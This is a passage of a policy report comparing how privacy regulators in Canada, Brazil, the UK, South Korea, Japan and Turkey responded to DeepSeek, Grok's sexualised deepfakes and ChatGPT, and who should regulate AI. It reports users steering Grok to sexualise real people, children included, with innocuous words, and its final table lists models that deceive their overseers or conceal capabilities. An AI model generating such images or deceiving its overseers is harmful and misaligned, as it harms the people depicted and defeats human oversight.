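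The authorities that objected to data going to China may not have been asking the same legal question. Christakis and Raj suggest that some confused two situations. The EU's transfer rules plainly apply when a company in Berlin passes customer records to a company in Hangzhou. It is doubtful that they apply if someone in Berlin types a prompt directly into a Chinese company's app, because no European company is exporting the data. The Chinese company may still have to follow the GDPR's other rules, including those on security. The PIPC had an easier case to make about Volcano Engine, because DeepSeek itself had passed users' prompts to another company.

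### Government-device bans

Many accounts of countries that "banned" DeepSeek don't distinguish privacy orders from rules for government devices. The US Defense Department, NASA and several US states restricted DeepSeek on security grounds, and governments in Australia, Taiwan, Canada, South Korea, Japan and several European countries also banned it on government devices, according to Christakis and Raj.

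A device ban is much like an employer's rule about work equipment. It doesn't require a finding that a company broke privacy law, and everyone else can still use the chatbot at home. The governments were worried about security flaws and access by Chinese intelligence services, which a Korean-language privacy policy would not address. South Korea could therefore consistently let DeepSeek return to the app stores while keeping it off officials' computers.

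### What the 960% figure measures

Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960%, to almost 11 times their starting level, in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. They summarize this as DeepSeek "surging 960% worldwide", but downloads don't measure use directly. They include people who opened the app only once, and exclude people who use the website or run DeepSeek's published models on their own computers.

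The study cites Microsoft research that puts DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Its share stayed low in the West. The study concludes that Western regulators constrained DeepSeek in their own markets but could not do so elsewhere, and that the prospect of losing a rich market is not always enough to make a company comply.

The figures are weaker evidence about enforcement than they appear. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in China, Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek did not face its best-known competitor in the places where it did best. In the West, competition and device bans may have held DeepSeek back as much as privacy regulators did. Growth in countries where no regulator tried to stop DeepSeek cannot show that an attempt would have failed.

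The figures do support the narrower conclusion that a company can ignore the Garante if it can grow tenfold without Italy. Christakis and Raj partly attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. They also suggest, more generously, that DeepSeek was a small company facing many regulators at once and had to choose which to answer first. As a side effect, the pressure on DeepSeek left more of the European market to American developers.

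### Grok and the sexualised images

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on X that worked on other people's photographs. Users found that harmless-looking words like "paint" or "floss" could make Grok produce sexualised pictures of real people. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children.

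Canada's federal privacy commissioner has published the fullest legal analysis, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is the federal privacy law for businesses. The commissioner took no position on the exact number of images. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, but xAI could not provide a comparable figure for its separate Grok app.

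The commissioner first held that a fake image is personal information because it appears to be about an identifiable person, even though what it depicts never happened. X and xAI argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. They therefore needed express consent from the people in the pictures, and they had no process for obtaining it.

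The law also lets companies use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner accepted that an image generator serves a genuine business interest, but not if it makes sexualised images of people without their consent. He recognised that checking the consent of everyone in every photograph might be impractical. The consent rule therefore required the companies to design Grok with safeguards strong enough to stop it from producing such images.

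The companies had not anticipated the problem in their risk assessments. xAI mentioned sexual exploitation in its assessment but treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk, and did not consider that large numbers of users might make them. X updated its own assessment only in March 2026, when it cited the December incident as evidence that its response plan worked. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. X also said it had cut violations by about half but did not give the original number.

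The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, but accepted four other recommendations: a formal process to anticipate privacy problems, yearly independent audits, regular monitoring for new deepfakes, and a progress report. Two of these are due around 11 December 2026, six months after the commissioner's report. The complaint was still unresolved when Dufresne published his findings, and he used the case to ask for powers to impose fines and make orders.

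Brazil's ANPD had more power and used it sooner. It acted with the consumer protection secretariat (Senacon) and federal prosecutors, each under its own legal mandate. The ANPD had received a complaint that Grok edited strangers' photographs without effective checks on consent, age or purpose. On 20 January 2026, the three bodies recommended changes and gave X 30 days to create ways to remove the images, according to *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok* (Nascimento, 2026).

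Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), consumer secretariat (Senacon) and federal prosecutors acted before the 30 days were up. On 11 February they concluded that X had offered no evidence for its claimed fixes, and that preliminary tests still produced sexualised images of minors and non-consenting adults. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to prevent such images immediately in every version of Grok, and to document the results within five business days. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* records that prosecutors also demanded monthly reports, and lists the investigations as continuing.

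Brazil has since extended its checks beyond X. The ANPD is monitoring how AI services and app stores prepare for a 2026 decree on intimate images published without consent. In late November the agency, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards against sexual images of children, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026). IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* raises the legal question of whether a synthetic image counts as biometric data. If it does, stricter rules would apply to making one.

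The UK divided the problem between two regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British privacy law, opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. According to ICO (2026), it is examining whether they used people's data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced an outcome.

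Ofcom, the online safety regulator, had opened its investigation three weeks earlier. It has to decide whether X protected people from illegal content, regardless of where the data came from. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but this was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

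South Korea's PIPC reportedly began a preliminary review of Grok in January. Turkey's KVKK opened its own investigation on the day of the Brazilian orders. By then, Indonesia had blocked the chatbot completely, according to TRT World. Even the tougher measures did not clearly solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported in October, citing Reuters, that an investigation had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

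The Canadian, British and Brazilian regulators asked much the same practical question, whether the safeguards worked. They had different powers when a company failed to prove that they did. Canada's regulator could ask X to switch off the image generator and accept a refusal, whereas Brazil's could threaten fines.

### ChatGPT: three years for an answer

Canada's federal commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published their joint findings on OpenAI on 6 May 2026. The federal office had opened its case in April 2023, within days of Italy's emergency order. The 128-page report covers seven legal issues, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026).

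Canadian privacy commissioners concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial law when it trained its early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They looked at scraped web pages, licensed datasets and users' conversations, according to DWW's *Canadian Privacy Regulators' Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released*. OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent, had not been open enough about it, and had produced false statements about people. Canadians also had trouble seeing, correcting or deleting their data, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

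The Canadian case ended in commitments from OpenAI. The official *Backgrounder* lists each jurisdiction's outcome separately, partly because the four offices enforce different statutes. Quebec's authority can impose fines, and those in Alberta and British Columbia can issue orders. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can only make recommendations and, if a company ignores them, go to court. He said that existing privacy law applies to AI but needs modernising.

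Canada's commissioners took three years to reach their findings, and by then OpenAI had replaced the models they had examined. Italy's emergency order, by contrast, changed ChatGPT within a month. The Canadian findings are still useful to people who want their data corrected and to developers planning the next model.

South Korea demanded much less of OpenAI. In July 2023 the PIPC fined the company 3.6 million won, under $3,000, for reporting the March leak too late. The leak had affected 687 users in the country. The PIPC treated the bug behind the leak as a reporting failure, although the same bug had prompted a much wider inquiry by the Garante.

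The law also differs between the Canadian and Italian cases. Canadian privacy law relies mainly on consent and has no general legitimate-interests ground like the one OpenAI chose in Italy. The same scraping could therefore be lawful in Italy, if OpenAI passed the balancing test, but unlawful in Canada.

The UK's ICO has tried to deal with many developers at once. In October 2026 it announced that ten developers of large AI models had made or promised changes to their data practices, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. This approach reaches more of the industry than one long case does, although the changes that are only promised count for less. The ICO is turning to AI agents next, and its official Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers,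 turns to AI agents*).

### What coordination commits anyone to

The broadest forum is the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together more than 130 privacy authorities every year. Its members adopted a resolution on generative AI in October 2023 and another, on the use of personal data to train AI models, in Seoul in September 2025. The 2023 resolution applies familiar principles, such as legal basis, purpose limitation and accuracy, to generative AI. Members endorse these principles and agree to cooperate, but companies don't have to obey the resolutions and members can't force one another to act on them.

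Joint statements are more direct because they set out what the signatories expect of companies. In August 2023 twelve authorities, including those of the UK, Canada, Australia and Morocco, told social networks that privacy law still protects personal data that anyone can read, and that they therefore had to guard their users' pages against unlawful scraping. Sixteen authorities signed a follow-up in October 2024, which added that social networks must follow privacy law when they train AI on their own users' data.

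In February 2026, while the Grok cases were starting, 61 authorities signed a statement on AI-generated images. They asked developers for safeguards against intimate images made without consent, clear information about what a system can do, fast removal when people complain, and stronger protection for children. A signatory commits to an interpretation of its own law and would find it awkward to argue later that such images fall outside its remit, but it does not promise to open a case, share evidence or impose a particular penalty.

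The G7 privacy authorities, which held their roundtable in Paris in June 2026, are a smaller group and can agree on more detail. Their communiqués set out common positions and future work but do not bind national regulators. They issued a joint statement on generative AI in Tokyo in June 2023, less than three months after the Italian order. The group includes Japan but not South Korea, Brazil or Turkey, so it lacks two of the authorities that have done the most to change how AI companies behave.

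Authorities can cooperate more closely by investigating a company together. The British and Canadian regulators did this after a data breach at 23andMe, a genetic testing company, and published their findings in June 2025. Britain's ICO fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian commissioner had no power to impose a fine. Sharing evidence saves time and makes contradictory findings less likely, but each regulator still has only the powers its own country's law gives it.

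### African authorities

Shared principles have spread much faster than the means to enforce them. The African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, entered into force in June 2023 and requires its parties to have a data protection authority. Kenya's 2019 act resembles the GDPR in many respects, with impact assessments and rights against automated decisions. But its maximum fine, the lower of 5 million shillings (about $39,000) and 1% of turnover, is negligible for a large AI developer.

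The regulators most active on DeepSeek were not in the places where it was most popular. Christakis and Raj cite estimates that give it 11–18% of the market across parts of Africa, with usage two to four times higher than in other regions. Their survey of privacy regulators' responses covers Europe and Asia, but it is not exhaustive, so an African authority may have acted with less publicity.

A court can sometimes make up for a weak regulator. In May 2023, Kenya's data commissioner told Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project run by Tools for Humanity, to stop collecting data, but the company continued until the government suspended the project that August. In May 2025, in a case brought by a civil society group, the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans, partly because paying people in cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. Brazil's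 data protection authority, the ANPD, had used similar reasoning when it banned such payments four months earlier, so the two countries reached compatible answers.

### Experiment or contradictory demands?

One defence of these differences is that nobody yet knows how best to regulate AI, so countries should try different methods and copy the ones that work. A single world regulator that chose the wrong method in 2023 would have imposed it on everyone. There is some evidence of copying. The ANPD measured Meta's notices to Brazilians against those the company had sent to Europeans. Regulators also learned from DeepSeek that a company may ignore a ban but respond to negotiation.

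Regulators made different demands of X over Grok, but the demands did not contradict each other. Brazil wanted documents within five business days and Canada wanted yearly audits, and X could have satisfied both by building a system that reliably refused to undress people. Answering each regulator separately was a burden, and would be a heavier one for a small developer, but the case gives little support to companies' objection that they cannot follow dozens of regulators who want different things.

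Training data are a harder case because a developer normally trains one model for the whole world. It can block an answer in Canada alone, but it cannot easily remove Canadians' data from a finished model. If countries disagree about when training needs consent, the developer has to follow the strictest rule everywhere or risk breaking it, and it will be tempted to take that risk if it considers the penalties small. Common rules would therefore be most useful for training, since developers can much more easily adapt to different national rules on what a chatbot may show local users.

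Hardly anyone measures the results of regulators' different responses to Grok. Brazil's tests were preliminary, X gave no baseline for its claim to have halved violations, and the Canadian commissioner said the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. Regulators could agree on one set of prompts, run it in each country in the same week and publish how often the product failed. That would show whether Brazil's orders had achieved more than Canada's recommendations, and it would not need a treaty. Tests that could produce sexualised images of children would need legal authorisation, because in many countries making such an image is a crime even for a tester.

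## Does the privacy regulator keep the job once a country passes an AI law?

South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws, and neither put its privacy regulator in charge. South Korea chose its science ministry, and Japan chose a headquarters made up of cabinet ministers. Brazil's Senate voted to make the country's privacy regulator, the ANPD, the coordinator of AI regulation, but the lower house has yet to vote on the bill. Turkey has several AI bills but has not passed any of them. All four privacy regulators keep their powers over personal data, and in South Korea those powers allow far larger fines than the AI law does.

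| | AI law or bill | Who leads on AI | Maximum fine under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Science ministry | 30 million won |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025 | AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister | None |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, awaiting a vote in the lower house | ANPD as coordinator, alongside sector regulators | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation |
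| Turkey | Several bills, none of them a general AI law in force | Undecided | Depends on the bill |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act increase with the risk. Any company offering generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Pelican, the hypothetical Toronto start-up, could meet both requirements for its chatbot with a notice and a watermark.

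Pelican's loan-screening tool would need much more work, because the Act classes AI used in loan decisions as "high-impact", along with AI used in hiring, medical care, energy supply and several other fields. Pelican would need a plan for managing the tool's risks and a way to explain its results and main criteria, as far as technically possible. It would also have to protect users, keep the tool under human supervision and document all of this. If Pelican is unsure whether a product counts as high-impact, it can ask the ministry.

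Separate safety duties apply to models trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) that also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky they are. That threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act and, by outside estimates, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The developer has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor it for safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

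Computing power is a convenient threshold because it is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can stay below the threshold and still build a model as capable as those above it.

The ministry can inspect a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. It can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order. It has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027, and to inspect companies during that time only in serious cases, such as a death.

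PIPA allows much larger fines. With annual Korean revenue of 100 billion won, Pelican would risk a fine of 3 billion won from the PIPC, a hundred times the ministry's maximum. A company that has to choose which regulator to respond to first will probably choose the PIPC.

The Act leaves PIPA in place, so the PIPC still decides whether a developer may train on personal data, send it abroad or reuse it under the special rule on original data. It also supervises the right to an explanation of an automated decision. Both laws therefore apply to the case of the baker whose loan application a bank rejected on Pelican's recommendation. The PIPC can ask the bank why it did not explain the rejection to her, while the ministry can ask Pelican whether its tool can produce an explanation. This division can work if the two bodies share what they learn. Otherwise, the bank and Pelican can each blame the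 other, the bank by pointing to the software and Pelican by pointing to how the bank used it.

The ministry also has a stronger conflict of interest than the PIPC does. It funds the development of Korean AI models, so it may have to enforce the Act against projects it is paying for.

### Japan's headquarters of ministers

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, imposes almost no obligations on companies. It set up the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister, to draft a national AI plan. The state can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

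The Act gives the PPC no role of its own. The commission's chair is not a minister and so has no automatic seat at the headquarters, although the headquarters can ask other public bodies for information and opinions. The PPC has contributed to AI policy mainly by reforming its own consent rules.

In January 2026, for example, Japan's Cabinet Office publicly asked X to improve its safeguards after Grok generated sexualised images. In Brazil, Canada and the UK, privacy regulators led or shared the response to the same images.

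The government plans to add penalties to the Act and will then have to decide who imposes them. A committee of ministers would be a bad judge of individual companies, because the same ministers want those companies to invest in Japan. The PPC is independent and has investigators, but they know personal data better than they know AI.

### Brazil's bill and its rivals

In May 2024, as the Senate was drafting Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's ANPD proposed a "hybrid" system in which sector regulators, such as the telecoms agency Anatel and the Central Bank, would work under one coordinating authority. It put itself forward as the most suitable coordinator (ANPD, 2024). The following month, a Senate commission's draft named the ANPD to the role, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024.

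Under the Senate's text, the sector regulators have the main role. According to Brasil de Fato, the new National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA) has full power to make rules, inspect and punish only where an activity has no regulator of its own. The Central Bank would therefore supervise Pelican's loan-screening tool, while the ANPD would supervise Pelican's chatbot for teenagers, which has no obvious sector regulator. Many of the AI products that people use every day would fall under this "residual" role.

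Senators also argued about who else should have a seat in the system. One amendment would have added three representatives of business confederations, according to the rapporteur's report published by the Senado Federal. The representatives would have brought knowledge of the market, but they would have had a conflict of interest because the body regulates their confederations' members.

Bill 2338 had a constitutional weakness because it came from a senator, and in Brazil only the president may propose laws that give new duties to executive bodies. A court could therefore strike out the part about the ANPD. According to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), the government sent a second bill, PL 6237/2025, to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, to avoid that risk.

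The government used the second bill to change who would be in charge. The bill would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence as the system's highest body, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD, according to the text reproduced by the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB (2026). The council would set the guidelines, and the ANPD and the sector regulators would carry them out. Two further committees would bring in experts and civil society, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The ANPD would go from coordinating the system to holding one of up to six seats on the council.

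Neither bill has moved quickly. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his text and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate must vote again on anything the Chamber changes, so agreeing in advance could save months. In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)). The Chamber does not appear to have voted since.

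The current Congress ends on 31 January 2027, but neither bill should lapse then, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that came from the Senate or the president. The content is less secure. According to Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, Ribeiro has argued for more flexible rules on the use of AI. The director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accuses him of hollowing out the regulation. His report could keep the ANPD as coordinator but leave it little to enforce.

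### Why technology companies worried about the ANPD

A Brazilian bill on digital markets would give another regulator, the competition authority Cade, wider powers over the largest platforms and create new duties for those platforms, according to *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (Vilanova, 2026), published before the Chamber voted. *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the Chamber had passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The government's original proposal gave Cade a Superintendence of Digital Markets, which could open cases and check whether companies met their duties. Correio da Manhã (2025) compared the superintendence to a regulatory agency for big tech.

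Cade and the ANPD could easily give a company opposite instructions. Cade might want a dominant platform to share its users' search histories to help smaller competitors, while the ANPD might want the platform not to share them. In *PL 4675*, Maranhão and Sousa (2026) criticise the bill for a lack of coherence between competition and data protection.

The Justice Ministry was a third contender. Machado da Costa reported that a new ministry initiative in September 2026 strengthened companies' fear that different parts of the government were competing to write the rules for platforms. The ANPD is in a weak position to compete because it is formally attached to the ministry, though the ministry cannot give it orders.

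Technology companies defended the ANPD even though it had fined TikTok only weeks earlier, probably because they prefer one regulator whose methods they know to several whose demands they can't predict. The ANPD's directors also serve fixed terms, while a ministry can change direction with each new minister.

Not everyone in Congress wants a weaker ANPD. In June 2026 the Senate's science and technology committee backed a bill that spells out the agency's power to check companies' security measures and punish them after data leaks, according to *Senado avança com projeto que amplia poderes da ANPD para fiscalizar vazamentos* (Coutinho, 2026). But the bill would strengthen the agency in its traditional work on personal data, which nobody is trying to take away, whereas the dispute is over AI and platforms.

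### Turkey's bills and the proposed authority

Chambers lists six Turkish bills that deal with AI. Only one, a January 2026 amendment that would let the KVKK fine platforms for AI-generated posts, would clearly strengthen the authority. Two bills, from November and December 2025, would require labels on AI-generated content and change the Internet Law. The November bill also has rules on human oversight of AI and on the liability of users and developers. The telecoms regulator BTK already carries out orders under the Internet Law, so it would probably gain more from these two bills than the KVKK would.

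Two more bills concern copyright. One, from April 2026, would make developers buy licences before they train on protected works. The oldest and broadest proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Bill of June 2024, sets out general principles, duties and oversight for AI but would not create its own regulator.

Without waiting for parliament, the president issued a decree in late 2025 that created a directorate in the industry ministry to develop AI policy and coordinate legislation. A second decree gave the Cybersecurity Presidency a directorate for the AI systems that public bodies use. In August 2026 the government announced a National AI Board to set priorities, steer investment and coordinate institutions (TRT Haber's *"Ulusal Yapay Zeka Kurulu" oluşturuluyor*). The competition authority has also opened an inquiry into the AI market. None of these bodies has taken a power away from the KVKK,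 but each makes the KVKK less likely to end up in charge.

A parliamentary research commission instead recommended, in February 2026, an AI law designed for Turkey and a dedicated authority. Its chair, Fatih Dönmez, repeated the proposal on 15 September, calling for a national AI safety strategy and a "Türkiye AI Authority" to coordinate the work, according to Haberler's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez* (2026). He argued that AI agents able to act with little human supervision have made safety a practical problem, and that Turkey should build up its capacity for oversight without slowing the technology (Anadolu Ajansı's *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*).

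Dönmez belongs to the governing AK Party, which gives the idea a better chance than an opposition bill would have. But in September he was still asking for what his commission had recommended in February. The government had also planned to align Turkish law with the EU's AI Act by the end of September 2026, but Turkey had no AI law by then.

### Staff, money and expertise

A regulator can do little with a legal mandate if it lacks the staff to carry it out. Brazil's ANPD had 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns, or about one for every million residents. That month it received its new duties under ECA Digital, the children's online safety law.

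The ANPD had held a selection process for up to 213 temporary staff, and the government had created 200 permanent posts for specialists in regulation and enforcement. If the agency fills every post and keeps its existing staff, it will have about 630 people, nearly three times as many as before. It is unlikely to reach that number soon, because permanent posts in the Brazilian civil service require a competitive examination, and people with the right skills can usually earn more at a technology company.

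The ANPD already has work for much of its extra capacity. Its draft regulatory agenda includes rules on how platforms report on and manage systemic risks, and standards for safe design. Both require an impact analysis. If Congress also puts the agency in charge of coordinating AI regulation, the agency will have to advise the Central Bank on credit models while it is still hiring staff who understand them.

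South Korea's PIPC has a similar problem, but because its caseload is growing. In July 2026 it told President Lee Jae-myung that cases were "surging" and that it needed a realistic number of investigators, ZDNet Korea reported. It plans to cope partly by sorting cases, with a special task force investigating any leak of more than a million records and a subcommittee handling minor cases in which the penalty is around 100 million won.

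The same plan gives the PIPC's staff much to do besides inspecting AI agents. They are to examine manipulative design in about 300 popular apps, assess the privacy policies of 52 companies and institutions, and oversee stricter rules for 387 important public databases. A single large leak at a retailer could also take investigators away from the AI inspections for months.

Penalties do not solve this, because a regulator normally cannot keep the money. The PIPC wants to put it into a fund for victims of leaks, and needs the budget ministry's cooperation to set that up. Such a fund is safer than paying investigators out of the fines they impose, which would give them a reason to impose more. But the commission still has to ask the government for its staff budget every year. So does Japan's PPC, and the Diet has requested more staff and money for it.

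Technical knowledge of AI tends to be found outside the privacy regulator. South Korea put its AI Safety Institute in a government electronics research institute, and Japan put its own in an agency under the industry ministry. These institutes employ people who test models, which few privacy investigators have done. A privacy regulator could borrow these people for an investigation, which would cost a short-staffed regulator much less than building a laboratory. The ANPD has less opportunity to borrow staff, which is a good reason for its planned AI centre.

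### Protection from ministers

The four privacy regulators are better protected from political pressure than the bodies likely to replace them.

| | Who chooses the members | Term | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPC (9) | The president appoints all nine; the prime minister proposes two, the chair two, the president's party two and other parties three | 3 years, renewable once | The prime minister cannot direct investigations or penalties |
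| ANPD (5) | The president nominates and the Senate confirms | Fixed and staggered | Directors lose office only by resigning, after a final conviction or through disciplinary proceedings |
| KVKK (9) | Parliament elects five and the president appoints four | 4 years, renewable | The law forbids anyone to give the board orders |
| PPC (9) | The prime minister, with the consent of both houses | 5 years, renewable | Members decide independently, and the prime minister can dismiss them only on listed grounds |

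These rules don't guarantee independence. A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it. This affects the PIPC most because it has the shortest terms. Korea compensates by reserving three seats for parties other than the president's, so at least some members would have no reason to help if the government wanted the commission to drop a case against a favoured company.

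A science minister has none of this protection. South Korea's president can replace the minister at any time and tell the ministry how strictly to apply the AI Basic Act. The same would be true of the ministers on Brazil's proposed council.

The regulator's independence matters because governments use AI too. According to a hearing record published by the Câmara dos Deputados, 42 Brazilian public bodies were using 117 AI systems, but only eight bodies had written guidelines. Suppose the welfare ministry used a model that wrongly stopped people's benefits. Under the government's bill, the minister responsible might sit on the council that sets the rules for such models. The ANPD's director would be the only council member the president could not dismiss over a disagreement.

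### Fines as evidence in a trade dispute

Pressure can also come from abroad. Coupang, an online retailer, does most of its business in South Korea, but its parent company is American and listed in New York. In November 2025 it disclosed a leak affecting about 33.7 million customer accounts, and several Korean authorities began investigating. In January 2026, two of its American investors, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked the US Trade Representative to investigate South Korea under Section 301 of the Trade Act. That section lets the United States impose tariffs on a country that treats American business unfairly.

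Exhibit 71 in the case is Yun's news report on the fines for Kakao Pay and Apple. The article does not cover Coupang's leak, so it must be there for comparison. Kakao Pay, a Korean company, had sent data about 40 million people to China and paid a fine of less than 6 billion won. An investor could argue that the Korean authorities treated a domestic company leniently and an American one harshly.

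The article is weak evidence for that. In the same decision, the PIPC fined Kakao Pay about two and a half times as much as Apple. Kakao Pay also sent the data deliberately, while Coupang lost it. A fair comparison would need a Korean retailer with a leak of similar size.

But the exhibit can affect the PIPC even if it persuades nobody in Washington. Most large AI developers are American, and the commission's maximum fines have risen. When the commission considers a large penalty against an American developer, it will know that the decision may come up in a tariff dispute that would cost Korean carmakers money. PIPA bars the prime minister from giving the commission orders, but the trade ministry can still explain to the commissioners what a fine might cost the country.

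Brazil also faces this risk, because the United States opened a Section 301 investigation in July 2025 that covered Brazil's treatment of digital trade. A regulator's best defence is to publish its reasons and its method for calculating a fine, so that anyone can check whether it treated a domestic company the same way. A ministry that was also negotiating tariffs would find it much harder to convince a foreign government that its enforcement decisions were separate from those talks.

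### A lead regulator, a group or a new body

The ANPD argues for one lead regulator because AI is used across sectors. A company might sell the same model to a bank, a hospital and a school, and three regulators could give it three answers about how to test the model. A privacy regulator already works across all sectors and has powers to investigate, so it can start at once.

Deputies have also heard the opposite argument, that the ANPD is an expert in data protection, most uses of AI involve no personal data, and each sector's agency should have the final word in its field. The coordinator's job would rotate, with the members electing one of themselves every two years. The point about expertise is fair for systems such as a model that controls a power grid, which may process no personal data and which an energy regulator will understand better. It is less convincing for chatbots, hiring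 tools and credit scores, which handle personal data constantly. Rotation would also waste experience, since the coordinator would have to hand over the job just as its staff had learned it.

The Senate's bill and the Brazilian government's bill both provide for a coordinated group of regulators but differ on who should lead it. Chambers expects Turkey to rely on its existing regulators in the same way until it has a general AI law. The advantage is that the Central Bank already knows how to recognise a bad loan and has inspectors inside the banks.

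Problems arise when regulators disagree. In a legal opinion, the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) asks how a regulator with only residual powers can also set general standards that the sector regulators must follow. For example, the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, might decide that every high-risk model needs an outside test for discrimination, while the Central Bank thinks that banks can test their own. A bank's customer would need to know which rule the bank has to follow. If the law calls for "harmonisation" without saying who decides, the courts will have to settle the question.

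Groups can still act quickly if they are small and their members want the same thing. The ANPD, the consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors went from recommendations to orders over Grok in less than a month, although no AI law required them to cooperate. A council of ministers with two advisory committees is unlikely to act as quickly.

Supporters of a separate AI body include the Turkish commission and the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has called for an AI law and an independent regulator (TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). Such a body could hire people who understand models, and it could investigate a dangerous system without first finding personal data in it. It would also be more independent than a ministry if the law gave its members fixed terms.

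The main drawback of creating a new authority is delay. Brazil passed its data protection law in August 2018. The ANPD, the authority that enforces it, began work in late 2020, gained the power to impose penalties in August 2021 and issued its first fine in July 2023, almost five years after the law passed. If Turkey passed a law creating an AI authority in 2027 and moved at the same pace, the authority would issue its first fine in about 2032. It would also compete with the KVKK for the same few specialists.

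A country can avoid most of that delay by making the privacy regulator temporarily responsible for AI products that no other body supervises, with a fixed date for handing them over to the new authority. The new authority could then take on staff who had already handled cases. Turkey would have to change Law No. 6698 to do this, because the KVKK's powers currently cover only personal data.

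## Which AI dangers can privacy powers reach, and which can they not?

A privacy regulator's powers depend on personal data, so they suit some AI harms much better than others. An ordinary order can usually stop the misuse of data, such as Kakao Pay's daily transfers to Alipay. The regulator has less power when a chatbot's answers harm a user, and almost none when a model breaks into a server that holds no personal data.

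| Harm | Fit | Hook in privacy law | What the hook misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or misused personal data | Good | Security, purpose limitation, breach notice | Trade secrets and other data about nobody |
| Face recognition | Good | Strict rules for biometric data | Cameras that only count people |
| Harmful profiling | Good | A profile of a person is personal data | Scores for a whole street or district |
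| Sexualised deepfakes | Partial | A fake image of a real person is personal data | Images of invented people |
| Chatbots used by children | Partial | Parental consent, the child's best interest | Bad advice that uses none of the child's data |
| Biased decisions | Partial | Accuracy, explanation, objection | Unfair rules applied to accurate data |
| AI agents with access to accounts | Partial | Security, limits on purpose | Mistakes with money or machinery |
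| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Poor | None, unless someone takes personal data | The help itself |
| Models that deceive their overseers | Poor | None | The deception |
| Concealed or unreleased capabilities | Poor | Only the data used in training | What the model can do |

### Harms that consist of misusing data

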